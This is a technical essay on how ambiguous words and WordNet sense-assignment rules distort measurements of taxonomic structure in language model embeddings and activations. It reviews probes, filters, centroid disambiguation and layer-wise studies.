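Under the closest-sense rule, "bank" is 1 unit from "slope" and 2 from "institution", but "slope" and "institution" are 9 apart. No three points in space can have these distances, because the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third. Treating the numbers as squared distances, as structural probes do, does not solve this. The ordinary distances would then be 1, about 1.4 and 3, and the first two still add up to less than the third. A structural probe trained on these numbers therefore cannot fit all of them. A rank correlation needs only the right order, which a vector for "bank" somewhere between "slope" and "institution" can provide.

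Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius (2020) argue in *Topology of Word Embeddings* that word vectors lie on something like a smooth surface pinched together at certain points, and that these points are the ambiguous words. This picture makes more sense of these distances. "Bank" would be a point where a region of landforms touches a region of companies. A path along the surface could cross from one region to the other through "bank", so "slope" and "institution" would be only three links apart. The closest-sense rule leaves them nine links apart, because it lets "bank" change its sense from pair to pair but does not allow paths to run through it.

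### Why many senses make a word look close to everything

Including all ten noun senses of "bank" makes the problem worse. They have nine different direct hypernyms, ranging from slope to flight maneuver, and the closest-sense rule places "bank" one link from each of them.

As a simplified example, suppose that the tree distance between any two senses is equally likely to be any whole number from 5 to 14, independently of the other distances. If each word has one sense, the average distance is 9.5. If each word has two senses, the rule takes the smallest of four distances, and with ten senses each, it takes the smallest of 100.

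| Senses per word | Pairs of senses | Average distance, closest-sense rule | Standard deviation, plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9.5 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 9 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 5.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 5.0 | 0.3 |

Real senses are not independent, so distances shrink less regularly in practice, but tree distance under this rule still partly measures how many senses WordNet lists for a word. Common words tend to have more senses, so they will look closer to everything else. The taxonomic correlation will then rise if the model also places common words closer together, and fall if it places them further apart, for reasons unrelated to the hierarchy.

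A researcher can check whether the number of senses per word affects the correlation by replacing each word's synsets with the same number of randomly chosen ones, recalculating the correlation, and repeating both steps several times. Any correlation that remains on average comes from the number of senses.

The last column of the table shows a different problem with taking the mean over all pairs of senses. The average distance stays at 9.5 however many senses the words have, but the distances vary less around that average as the number of senses grows. Under this rule, two words with ten senses each are almost never close together or far apart, even if their most common senses are.

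### A mean weighted by frequency

Weighting each sense by its share of a word's occurrences reduces that crowding, because rare senses then count for little. For words x and y, the weighted mean is:

M(x, y) = Σ αₛ βₜ tree(s, t)

Here αₛ is the share of x's occurrences that have sense s, βₜ is the share of y's occurrences that have sense t, and the sum covers every pair of senses. When each word has one dominant sense, the result is close to the distance between those two senses.

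This rule also suits vectors that blend several senses. Suppose that each word's vector is the weighted sum of its sense vectors, and that the squared distances between sense vectors equal tree distances exactly. The squared distance between the two words is then:

||x − y||² = M(x, y) − ½M(x, x) − ½M(y, y)

M(x, x) is the average distance between two senses of x drawn at random with the same weights, counting zero when both draws give the same sense. It is large for a word whose common senses lie far apart in WordNet and zero for a word with one sense. The plain weighted mean leaves out these corrections, so it overstates the distance between ambiguous words and other words.

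For "bank" with equal weights, M(x, x) is half of 12, or 6. The mean distance to "slope" is also 6, and subtracting half of M(x, x) leaves 3, the distance found earlier for an equal blend. Squaring the distances does not change Spearman's correlation.

The corrected mean has the best theoretical case of these rules for unembedding vectors, but it depends on those vectors weighting senses by frequency, which researchers have not established for modern language models. It also needs a reliable source of weights. SemCor gives the riverside sense of "bank" 56% of the weight in the two-sense example, which is probably far too much for web text, and it gives no weight to senses its taggers never used.

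If reliable sense frequencies are not available, a study can report its result under both the first-sense and closest-sense rules. A large difference between the results would mean that the correlation depends heavily on how the study treats ambiguity, while a small one would suggest that it doesn't, although both rules could still choose the wrong sense for the same words.

### Counting a word under every sense

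Another approach is to start with a WordNet concept instead of a word, collect all the words below it, and test whether the model represents them as a group. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe et al., 2024) does this for 593 noun and 364 verb concepts, using the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B.

The paper defines each concept's group as the words listed in any synset below that concept, and describes no step for removing ambiguous words or giving them less weight. "Dog" therefore counts as an animal, but also as a person because of the sense "cad", as food because of "frankfurter" and as an artifact because of "andiron".

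Park and colleagues also added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and kept only concepts with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. The extra forms can introduce new ambiguity. For example, the capitalised "Turkey" would count as a bird, although it usually names a country.

To find a vector for each concept, they first rescaled the unembedding space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. They then split the concept's words at random, using 70% to estimate the vector and 30% to test it. For the estimate, they used a variant of linear discriminant analysis to find a direction along which the concept's words have values similar to each other and different from those of other words.

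The test measures how far each word's vector extends along the concept's vector, on a scale where 1 means full membership and 0 means none. For most noun concepts, test words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, this pattern disappeared. Results were similar for a larger model, LLaMA-3-8B, and for the verb hierarchy in Gemma.

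Ambiguous words probably affect the spread of the scores in this test more than the average. Suppose the vector for "dog" is a weighted sum of its sense vectors, with 95% of the weight on the animal sense. If each sense vector scored exactly 1 or 0, "dog" would score 0.95 as an animal and at most 0.05 as food. Under the any-sense rule, both scores should be 1. But the method sets the scale so that the training words average exactly 1. A food concept with many words like "dog" could still average close to 1 on new words, with unambiguous foods scoring above 1 and ambiguous words far below.

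### Does the any-sense rule create the hierarchy?

Park and colleagues also tested their theory's prediction that the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". In other words, making a text more about animals in general should not make it more about mammals in particular. They found these right angles across the WordNet hierarchy.

The word groups themselves can produce this result. Every word under "mammal" is also under "animal", whichever of its senses put it there. Suppose that word vectors are random, at right angles to one another and of equal squared length L, and represent each concept by the average of its words. If "mammal" has 50 words and "animal" has those 50 plus 150 others, then:

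mammal · animal = 50L / (50 × 200) = L / 200

animal · animal = 200L / (200 × 200) = L / 200

The products mammal · animal and animal · animal are equal, so (mammal − animal) · animal is zero. This puts mammal − animal at a right angle to animal even though the vectors contain no information about meaning. Park and colleagues give a version of this derivation and find the same effect with shuffled vectors.

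To separate the effect of meaning from that of shared words, Park and colleagues estimated each concept from a separate random 70% of its words, so some words used for "mammal" were missing from the set used for "animal". The right angles then disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. Park presented this result in reply to *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, which reports right angles even among categories that should not have them.

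This control addresses words that a concept shares with its parent. The any-sense rule also makes unrelated concepts share words, as food and people share "dog", which could make their vectors look similar. Shuffled vectors can test for this, because any similarity between two concepts in the shuffled data must come from shared words. Park and colleagues found that the shuffled vectors of concepts below "animal" had cosine similarities close to 0 unless one concept contained the other. Accidental overlap therefore had little effect in that part of WordNet, but abstract nouns may behave differently.

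Park and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate the word lists for the paper's best-known pictures, which show animals dividing neatly into mammals, birds and fish, and then checked the lists by hand. They did this because they found WordNet's subdivisions of animals, such as "chordate" and "aquatic vertebrate", unintuitive. Since the pictures do not use WordNet's word groups, they cannot show how well the any-sense rule works.

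### When a study draws its words from synsets

A study can also apply the any-sense rule by drawing its words from synsets. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, drew 1,000 word pairs from WordNet for each of four relations, including synonymy and hypernymy. They put the pairs into neutral sentences such as "A and B are connected" and trained classifiers to identify the relation from a model's activations.

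A pair drawn this way has the right relation for at least one sense of each word, but that sense may be rare. "Bank" and "container" could count as a hypernym pair because a bank can be a money box. At the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the classifiers recognised 98% of antonym pairs but only 75% of hypernym pairs and 74% of synonym pairs. Rare senses could explain some of the errors. A researcher could test this by comparing accuracy on pairs that depend on rare senses with accuracy on pairs that depend on common ones.

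Restricting a study to one part of WordNet makes it easier to choose a sense. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) collected terms from five domains: animals, plants, food, events and cognition. Within the animal domain, "crane" has to be the bird, even though WordNet lists the novelist first. Restricting the domain does not change the word's unembedding vector, however, which still reflects mentions of construction cranes in the training text.

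## What is gained and lost by removing ambiguous words?

A study can avoid choosing between the senses of "bank" by leaving the word out. If every remaining word has only one synset, the tree distances no longer depend on a sense rule, and no vector blends several meanings. But the remaining words differ from the ones people use most, so a correlation measured on them may not hold for the rest of the vocabulary.

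### Strict filters and filters by dominance

The strictest filter keeps only monosemous words, those with a single WordNet sense, as Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues did when they tested BERT. This removes very common nouns such as "time", "plant" and "dog", although most WordNet nouns remain. In the WordNet 3.0 statistics that Ubuntu publishes among its online manual pages, 101,863 of 117,798 nouns (86%) have only one noun sense, but that total includes phrases and rare terms. The other 15,935 nouns have 2.79 senses on average.

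A word with one noun sense can still be a verb, as "bicycle" is, so a strict filter for unembedding vectors should count senses across all parts of speech. WordNet can also lack a sense that is common in a model's training text. For example, WordNet 3.0 lists "android" only as a humanlike robot, but on the web the word often refers to phone software.

A dominance filter is more lenient and keeps an ambiguous word if one sense accounts for most of its uses, for example at least 90% of its occurrences in tagged text. This retains many common words, and the remaining error should be small, because a blended vector with 90% of its weight on one sense stays close to that sense. However, the shares are hard to estimate. If a word occurs only twice in SemCor and is tagged with the same sense both times, that sense's share is 100%, but two occurrences are weak evidence.

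### How the monosemy score works

Nava and Wyart used a version of the second approach. They started with nouns that appear both in WordNet and in their co-occurrence data, excluded phrases and hyphenated words, and required each noun to match a single token in the vocabulary of Gemma 2B. This left 17,566 lemmas. For each lemma ℓ and synset s, they then computed a monosemy score:

monosemy(ℓ, s) = count(ℓ, s) / Σₛ′ count(ℓ, s′)

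Here count(ℓ, s) is the number of times ℓ appears in sense s in WordNet's tagged text, and the sum covers all senses of ℓ, including verb senses. Suppose a lemma has two noun senses with counts of 18 and 2. Their scores are 18/20 = 0.9 and 2/20 = 0.1. If the lemma also occurred 20 times as a verb, the scores would fall to 0.45 and 0.05. Including verb senses is appropriate because a word's unembedding vector also covers its use as a verb.

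For each synset, Nava and Wyart kept the lemma with the highest score, breaking ties by choosing the more frequent word. They dropped synsets in which no lemma ranked first. This left 11,735 synset–lemma pairs, so they removed at least a third of the lemmas. Some of those may have been unambiguous, since only one of a synset's synonyms could represent it.

Nava and Wyart use the score to compare lemmas within a synset, and they describe no minimum. A lemma with a score of 0.1 can therefore represent a synset if the other lemmas score lower or if there are no others. "Bank" is the only lemma in several of its ten synsets. It occurs 25 times in the riverside sense and 20 times in the financial sense, so its riverside score is at most 25/45, or 0.56. Nava and Wyart required each remaining word to have one synset, but they do not explain what happens to a lemma that has the highest score in several.

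Missing counts cause a different problem. A lemma with no tagged occurrences scores zero, even if WordNet lists only one sense for it. Suppose such a single-sense word shares a synset with the lemma from the example above, in that lemma's rarer sense. The method chooses the ambiguous lemma, which scores 0.1, although the single-sense word would have been better. If both score zero, the method chooses the more frequent word, and frequent words tend to be more ambiguous.

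Nava and Wyart's analysis leaves out ambiguous words only in a limited sense, although they write that it excludes them. Their main example, a small taxonomy of organisms, includes "plant" and "tree", which in WordNet 3.0 can also mean a factory and a kind of diagram. Their procedure gives each word one synset, but the model's vector for "plant" still reflects sentences about factories.

### Removing synsets changes the distances

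Filtering out words need not change the WordNet hierarchy. Researchers can still measure the distance between the synsets of two remaining words along the full set of links, including links through synsets whose words they removed. Nava and Wyart did this in one analysis, but their main tests needed trees with a usable word at every node, so they built a smaller hierarchy in two steps.

They first gave every synset a single parent, choosing the one that put the synset furthest from the root. Person therefore kept its longer path, through organism. Then they removed every synset without an eligible word and attached the synsets below it to its nearest remaining ancestor.

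The paths from "bank" illustrate the second step. The synsets for financial institution, social group and physical entity have only phrases as lemmas, so the filter removes them. If everything else on the two paths stays, the distances change as follows:

| Pair of synsets | Full WordNet | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Slope and object | 2 | 2 |
| Bank (financial) and institution | 2 | 1 |
| Slope and institution | 9 | 7 |
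| Bank (riverside) and bank (financial) | 12 | 9 |

If every distance shrank by the same proportion, the ranks would stay the same and so would Spearman's correlation. Here the first two pairs start equally far apart but only one moves closer, so the ranks change. Such changes could raise the correlation if the missing levels are ones that ordinary language ignores, such as "physical entity", or lower it if they mark real distinctions. The changes also depend on the tokenizer, since a synset may disappear when the model splits its only word into two tokens. Two models with different vocabularies could end up with different trees, so a fair comparison needs one list of words that both can represent.

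Nava and Wyart found that their measure of co-occurrence fell roughly exponentially with distance, both along the original WordNet links and in the reduced hierarchy, so joining the links did not create that pattern.

### What the filtered words showed

Nava and Wyart sampled small trees from the reduced hierarchy instead of computing a taxonomic correlation. Each tree had 15 words: a root, its two children, four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren. For each tree, they made one table of the similarities between words that their theory predicts from tree distance, and another of the dot products of the words' actual vectors.

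They then compared the tables' leading eigenvectors, which describe the main patterns in each table. In the theory, the first pattern depends only on a word's level in the tree, the next separates the two largest branches (such as plants and animals), and later ones separate smaller branches. The measure of agreement for the first k patterns is:

g(k) = (1/k) Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)²

Here uᵢ and vⱼ are the first k eigenvectors of the two tables. The value is 1 if the two sets span the same space, and about k/15 for a random set.

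Nava and Wyart tested word2vec-style vectors, calculated from word co-occurrences in English Wikipedia, and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. Both agreed with the theory far better than a baseline that shuffled the vectors among all the words, and better than a stricter baseline that shuffled only the 15 vectors within each tree. The stricter baseline keeps the same words and the same similarities, so the agreement must depend on where each word is in the hierarchy.

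Only 21 synsets could be the root of a complete 15-word tree. With seven-word trees the number rose to 144, and agreement was still above the within-tree baseline for most of them. Agreement was much weaker, though still above the baselines, for activations from the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model. Nava and Wyart obtained these activations by giving the models isolated words such as "Animal", so the models had no context to settle the meaning of an ambiguous word.

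They also repeated Park and colleagues' right-angle test on artificial vectors derived only from their fitted curve. These vectors represent nodes of the hierarchy directly, so none blends several senses. The angles were again close to 90 degrees, which suggests that neither ambiguous words nor a special mechanism for hierarchy is needed to produce them.

The shuffled baselines show that the filtered list and the shape of the trees do not produce the agreement on their own. They cannot show whether the agreement would be weaker for the words the filter removed. That would require running the same test on ambiguous words, or on lists with and without the filter.

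### Finding a distinctive name for each synset

Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, wanted to cover as much of WordNet as possible. They argued that keeping only words with one synset would leave too small a part of the hierarchy. Instead, they looked for the lemma most specific to each synset:

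1. List the lemmas of every noun synset.
2. If a synset has lemmas that no other synset lists, assign those lemmas to it and delete its shared lemmas from its list.
3. Repeat, because each deletion can leave a lemma in only one remaining list.
4. For lemmas that are still ambiguous, remove synsets with nothing below them in the hierarchy. Orhan and colleagues assumed that a word without context should have a general meaning rather than a very specific one.
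5. Keep each synset that now has a lemma of its own, and choose the most frequent such lemma.

The fourth step removed 9,593 synsets. Orhan and colleagues also restricted the list to words that occur in LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks, so they could compare text models with speech models. The final set, WordNet–Nouns, has 35,352 synset–lemma pairs, equal to about 43% of WordNet's noun synsets.

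The procedure makes each label unique, but it doesn't account for how people use the words. The financial sense of "bank" has three other lemmas, including "banking company", that belong to no other synset. The second step therefore removes "bank" from the list for financial institutions and uses one of these phrases as the label.

The procedure can assign a word to the wrong sense. For example, "tiger" can mean a fierce person or the animal, and the animal's synset also contains "Panthera tigris". If the second step is followed literally, it assigns "Panthera tigris" to the animal and deletes "tiger" from that list. "Tiger" now appears only under the fierce person, so the next round assigns it there. A strict filter would have removed the word instead of keeping it under the wrong sense. Orhan and colleagues do not report how often this happened. A researcher could find out by comparing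 the assigned senses with the most common ones in tagged text.

### What speech models reveal about compounds

Orhan and colleagues trained structural probes with 200 dimensions to predict tree distances between these nouns, and tested them on held-out nouns. The table gives the best correlation across layers for some of the models. They call the scores Spearman correlations in their methods, but Pearson correlations in the appendix. Wav2Vec 2.0 takes speech instead of text, so they used a speech synthesizer to pronounce each noun.

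| Model | Training data | Best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Text | 0.42 |
| Llama 2 13B | Text | 0.415 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Text | 0.29 |
| Pythia 70M | Text | 0.118 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, 315M | English speech | 0.147 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, 315M | French speech | 0.126 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, 94M | English speech | 0.104 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, 94M | Music | 0.070 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, 94M | Environmental sounds | 0.065 |

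The music model cannot have learned much about English nouns, yet it scored two-thirds as high as the English speech model of the same size. Orhan and colleagues attribute most of the speech models' scores to sound. "Dog" and "hunting dog" are close in WordNet, and they sound alike because one name contains the other. A probe can therefore predict that they are close without any information about what a dog is.

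Text models can use the same clue, perhaps even more easily, since "dog" is typically the same token in both names, while a speech model has to recognise a similar stretch of sound. Subtracting the music model's 0.07 from Llama's 0.415 would therefore not reliably remove the contribution of shared words. A closer control would give every token a random vector, average these vectors for each name and train the same probe on the averages. Any correlation above zero on new names would come from shared tokens. Still, shared words alone cannot easily explain the increase from 0.118 to 0.29 across the Pythia models, which were all tested on the same nouns.

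Limisiewicz and Mareček obtained 0.82 without removing ambiguous words, but the difference between that result and these does not measure the effect of ambiguity. Their probes compared words within a sentence, and the same words could occur in training and test sentences, while Orhan and colleagues tested isolated nouns from across the hierarchy.

*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) excludes phrases, names and abbreviations because understanding them can require encyclopedic knowledge or complex ways of combining word meanings. Nava and Wyart also exclude phrases from their word list, so compounds like "hunting dog" cannot explain their main results.

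### Which words survive a filter?

In the 1940s, the linguist George Zipf observed that more frequent words tend to have more meanings. *Polysemy and Brevity versus Frequency in Language* (Casas, Hernández-Fernández et al., 2019) tested this by comparing each word's number of WordNet synsets with its frequency in Wikipedia and in conversations between adults and children. In English, the correlation was positive and statistically significant for every combination tested.

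Bond, Janz and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Zipf’s meaning-frequency law with wordnets as sense inventories*, fitted a curve to the relationship. They ranked words by frequency in a corpus of English web text and averaged the number of senses over groups of 500 ranks. The average was roughly proportional to:

rank^(−0.42)

A group of words ten times further down the list therefore has about 38% as many senses on average. The curve explained 98% of the variation between groups of 500 ranks, but only 22% between single words, and 11% between single words in a corpus of Reuters news. *Accurate and Efficient Statistical Testing for Word Semantic Breadth* (2026) cites this contrast as a reason to separate overall trends from uncertainty about individual words.

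Common words strongly tend to have more senses, so removing ambiguous words from a large list will make the remaining words rarer on average. But frequency only weakly predicts how many senses a single word has, and words of similar frequency can have very different numbers of senses. A researcher can therefore compare ambiguous and unambiguous words that are equally common, without confusing ambiguity with frequency.

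Other rules can partly reverse the filter's effect. Tokenizers usually keep common words whole and split rare ones, so Nava and Wyart's single-token requirement favors common words. Orhan and colleagues allowed phrases and preferred names specific to one synset, which favors rarer terms. For the meaning "a sloping bank", their procedure may have to choose between technical terms such as "camber".

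### How selection can push the correlation up or down

Removing words that have the wrong synset or a vector that blends several senses should raise the correlation, unless the errors happened to fit the model's distances. Removing words also changes the vocabulary, which affects the correlation separately.

- **Rarer words** give a model fewer examples to learn from. Their vectors may be less accurate, which would lower the correlation.
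- **Technical terms** could raise it. Many are names of plants, animals or chemicals, and texts often introduce them by stating the category they belong to. WordNet also arranges many of these terms by scientific classification.
- **Compounds** can raise it through shared words, as the speech models suggest.

Results from the speech models support the point about compounds, and the studies of word frequency support the claim that the words left after filtering are rarer. Neither shows how much rarity or technical vocabulary changes a taxonomic correlation.

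A filter also changes the spread of tree distances. General concepts near the top of the hierarchy often have common, ambiguous names, such as "group" and "plant". Removing these can leave a list with a narrower or wider range of distances than the original. For an ordinary correlation, if the relationship is linear with constant scatter and the filter selects pairs only by tree distance, the effect is:

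r_new = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Here r is the original correlation and u is the new standard deviation of the tree distances divided by the old one. If r is 0.50 and the standard deviation shrinks by 30%, the correlation falls to 0.37. If it grows by 30%, the correlation rises to 0.60. The model represents the hierarchy equally well in all three cases.

Neither Nava and Wyart nor Orhan and colleagues report results for the same model with and without their filter. Even that comparison would mix the effect of ambiguity with the effects of selection. A better test would use three lists: the full list, the filtered list, and a sample of the full list that matches the filtered one in word frequency, number of tokens, proportion of compounds and spread of tree distances. The difference in correlation between the filtered list and the matched sample would mostly reflect ambiguity, while the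 difference between the full list and the matched sample would show how much the correlation changes because the study uses other words.

### Counting senses as a check

A study can also keep its ambiguous words and check whether they affect the result. Shani and colleagues did this with 1,049 items from psychology experiments. They ruled out ambiguity as an explanation for their findings because most of the items had only one or two synsets. Another 141 lemmas were missing from WordNet, so they had no synset count.

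The number of senses alone does not show how badly a word's vector is blended. Shani and colleagues treat items with one or two senses as unambiguous, but a word with two equally common, unrelated senses can have a badly blended vector. Their own example, "bat", would have this problem with just two senses, the animal and the piece of sports equipment. A high count can also mislead, since 24 of the 28 synsets for "saw" belong to the verb "see", whose past tense is "saw". Those senses are relevant to the fixed vector for "saw", but much less so when the model reads "This is a saw."

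One finding was that models poorly reproduce human ratings of how typical an item is of its category, such as a robin among birds. For most models, the correlation with these ratings was below 0.2. This test uses one rating per item rather than one distance per pair, so an ambiguous word spoils only its own entry. If the errors are random, they reduce the correlation by the share of items they spoil. Ambiguity would have to spoil 60% of the items to reduce a correlation of 0.50 to 0.20. If it spoiled 25%, a measured correlation of 0.20 would imply a true correlation of only 0.27.

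Random errors therefore probably do not explain the weak correlations, which supports Shani and colleagues. Systematic errors could matter more. People rate an orange as a highly typical fruit, but the color sense may pull the vector for "orange" away from other fruit and make it look less typical to the model. "Bat" could have the opposite effect. People consider a bat an atypical bird, and the sports sense may move its vector further from birds, so the model agrees with people for the wrong reason. If a quarter of the items had a correlation of −0.40 and the rest had one of 0.40, the overall correlation could be 0.20:

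0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × (−0.40) = 0.20

The most direct check would be to compute the correlation for items with only one sense and compare it with the correlation for ambiguous items of similar frequency. Shani and colleagues report the distribution of sense counts, but not how their scores vary with it. Ambiguity is less of a problem for their comparisons between models, because every model is given the same words, although some models may handle ambiguity better than others.

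The number of senses is also a crude measure of how much damage ambiguity can do. The average tree distance between two randomly drawn uses of a word, which is M(x, x) in the frequency-weighted mean, is more informative. Suppose two words each have two senses 12 links apart. If the first word's senses are equally common, its average is 6. If the second word's main sense accounts for 99% of its uses, its average is only 0.24.

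## Do a model's activations separate the senses of a word in context?

A study that takes activations from full sentences can use the sense tags in SemCor to match each occurrence of a word to the synset for its sense. This helps only if the model's activations also differ by sense. If "bank" had nearly the same activation in every sentence, its correctly tagged occurrences would have several positions in WordNet but nearly the same position in the model's activation space.

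Evidence that activations separate word senses appeared soon after Google released BERT in 2018. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, plotted BERT's activations for "die" in Wikipedia sentences and saw separate clusters for three meanings. Within one cluster, a sentence's position varied with the number of people who died. *Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (2019) reports clear clusters for some senses in BERT, but hardly any in Flair, an older model.

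In *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021), clustering BERT's activations for "magazine" separated the three related senses, such as the publisher and the publication's content, from the unrelated sense of a storage place. Clustering worked less well for "newspaper", separating the organisation from the physical object but splitting sentences about the newspaper's content between the two.

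### Comparing a word with the average for each sense

Plots and clusters suggest that activations differ by sense, but not how reliably. The usual way to measure this is the centroid method:

1. Collect sentences in which people have tagged a word with its sense, and set some aside for testing.
2. Run the other sentences through the model and record the word's activation at one layer. If the word consists of several tokens, average their activations.
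3. For each sense s, average the activations h₁, h₂, ... from its N tagged sentences. The result is the sense's centroid:

   c_s = (h₁ + h₂ + ... + h_N) / N

4. For each test sentence, compute the cosine similarity between the word's activation and the centroid of each of its senses. Pick the sense with the highest similarity.
5. Count how often this choice matches the tag, and repeat the procedure for every layer.

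If a researcher uses 80% of SemCor's tagged occurrences of "bank" for the averages, the riverside centroid comes from 20 activations and the financial one from 16. If "bank" in a test sentence about a canoe has a similarity of 0.62 with the riverside centroid and 0.55 with the financial one, the method picks the riverside sense.

Loureiro, Rezaee and colleagues (2021) found in *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* that averaging activations from just three sentences per sense worked well, and that adding more sentences improved the results only slightly.

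The method uses only which centroid is closer, so it would also pick the riverside sense if the similarities were 0.62 and 0.61. Accuracy can therefore be high even when the senses are very close together. A taxonomic correlation depends on the distances themselves, so how far apart the senses are must be measured separately.

Coenen and colleagues built centroids from SemCor and tested them on the standard disambiguation texts. The method reached an F1 score of 71.1, compared with 64.8 for always choosing a word's most frequent sense. The difference of about six points understates what the activations contribute, because the test texts include words with only one sense and because the method fell back on the most frequent sense for words that SemCor lacks.

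They also trained a linear map to bring activations with the same sense closer together. It reduced each activation from 768 numbers to 128 with almost no loss of accuracy. But a random map to 128 numbers scored less than two points lower, so the result is weak evidence that BERT stores senses in a special part of its activation space.

### Which layers separate WordNet's senses?

In *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?*, Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli (2025) applied the centroid method to every layer of several encoders, models that use the words on both sides of a token. They removed words with only one sense and, in their main test, senses with fewer than five examples. They ran the test separately on SemCor and on example sentences from the Oxford Dictionary of English, which has its own list of senses.

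The table gives F1 scores for four models with 12 layers each.

| Model | SemCor, layer 1 | SemCor, best layer | SemCor, layer 12 | Oxford, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (uncased) | 46.7 | 69.2 (layer 10) | 67.9 | 88.7 (layer 11) |
| RoBERTa | 49.1 | 69.7 (layer 10) | 65.6 | 87.7 (layer 11) |
| ELECTRA | 48.2 | 70.2 (layer 9) | 67.0 | 86.6 (layer 5) |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 49.0 | 71.1 (layers 7 and 8) | 55.2 | 90.5 (layer 7) |

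Every model improved greatly after the first layer, as expected if sense information comes from context. DeBERTa-v3 lost much of this improvement by the last layer. BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in hidden words, while ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3 learn to detect words that another model has replaced. The last layers may adapt the activations to the model's training task and lose some information about word meaning.

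Teglia and colleagues also trained a full disambiguation system on DeBERTa-v3. It scored 79.5 with either all 12 layers or only the first seven, so the later layers didn't help it choose a sense.

Scores were nearly 20 points higher for the Oxford senses than for WordNet's. The number of senses per word does not explain this gap, since the tested words averaged 2.93 senses in the Oxford data and 2.82 in SemCor. The number of examples does not explain it either, since DeBERTa-v3 still scored about 17 points higher on the Oxford data with exactly five examples per sense.

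Teglia and colleagues then compared pairs of sentences containing the same word. At layer 8 of DeBERTa-v3, the average cosine similarities were:

| Data | Same sense | Different senses |
|---|---|---|
| SemCor | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Oxford | 0.66 | 0.17 |

They attribute the gap in accuracy mainly to the example sentences. Dictionary editors may choose examples that illustrate one sense clearly, while SemCor's sentences come from ordinary texts.

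The Oxford similarity between senses was already only 0.26 at layer 1, compared with 0.80 for SemCor. Activations at layer 1 mostly reflect word form, so differences in meaning can hardly explain this. Something else about the data or the calculation may have contributed. It is safer to rely on SemCor for comparisons with WordNet, and there the difference between 0.58 and 0.46 is modest.

Models separate unrelated meanings more reliably than closely related ones. Teglia and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lorenzo Proietti and others in which language models distinguished homonyms with up to 95% accuracy, also without special training. The scores of about 70% on SemCor are therefore probably due more to WordNet's closely related senses than to confusion between unrelated meanings, such as a river bank and a bank that makes loans.

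### How far apart are two meanings in a left-to-right model?

Teglia and colleagues tested only encoders. The models behind chatbots usually process text from left to right, and Scott and colleagues measured how three such models represent words with two meanings. Their results for Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, include 166 homonyms, each in two different sentences. At every layer, they computed the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between each homonym's two activations.

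As a control, they compared activations for the same word in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The table gives the median distances.

| Layers of Llama 3.2 3B | Two meanings | Reordered sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Early (0–6) | 0.483 | 0.113 |
| Middle (7–16) | 0.546 | 0.223 |
| Late (17–27) | 0.482 | 0.190 |

Distances between meanings were larger at every layer than distances between a sentence and its reordered control, so a change in word order alone cannot explain them. But the control keeps the same words, while the homonym sentences differ in vocabulary, topic and often part of speech. "Bear", for example, is a noun for the animal in one sentence and a verb in another. A stricter control would use two different sentences in which the word has the same sense.

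In the encoder DeBERTa-v3, SemCor sentences with different senses of a word were 0.54 apart at layer 8, and sentences with the same sense were 0.42 apart. More than three-quarters of the distance between senses was therefore present even when the sense stayed the same. If Llama behaves similarly, most of its 0.546 distance comes from differences between the sentences other than the word's sense.

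The other two models showed the same rise and fall. In Qwen2.5 32B, the median distance rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle layers, then fell to 0.42 in the late layers. GPT-2 Small had much smaller distances, with averages of 0.07, 0.22 and 0.17.

Scott and colleagues found no clear difference between homonyms and words with related meanings. For example, the average distance in GPT-2's middle layers was 0.215 for homonyms and 0.188 for related meanings. However, the related meanings they used, such as the animal and the computer device called a "mouse", occur in very different contexts. The company and building senses of "bank" share many contexts and would be a harder test. The result therefore does not show that models separate every pair of related senses as well as they separate homonyms.

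The smaller distances in late layers do not mean the model has lost the distinction. Scott and colleagues copied a word's activation from one sentence into the other and let the model continue from there. About 30% of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the source sentence when they did this in Llama's early layers, compared with about 95% in the late layers.

Part of this result is inevitable because the model computes its prediction from the final activation, so copying that activation also copies the prediction. The experiment also cannot separate meaning from grammar, because different words follow a noun than a verb. But it shows that two late activations can be fairly close and still lead to very different predictions. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites these findings as a reason to inspect every layer, not only the last.

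The middle layers are a sensible starting point for left-to-right models, but the best depth varies by model. Among the encoders, the best layer for SemCor ranged from 7 to 10 out of 12. A researcher can choose a layer by running the centroid test on tagged text, then compute the taxonomic correlation on different words. Choosing the layer with the highest taxonomic correlation would favor a layer that fit those words best by chance.

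### When the clue comes after the word

A left-to-right model cannot use words that come later in the text. Attention gives each token a weighted sum of information from other tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the mask that sets the weights for later tokens to zero. The fifth token's activation can therefore depend only on the first five tokens.

In "The bank of the river was muddy", the model's activation for "bank" depends only on the words "The bank". The word "river" cannot affect it at any layer, however large the model is. An encoder such as BERT can use "river" because its attention runs in both directions.

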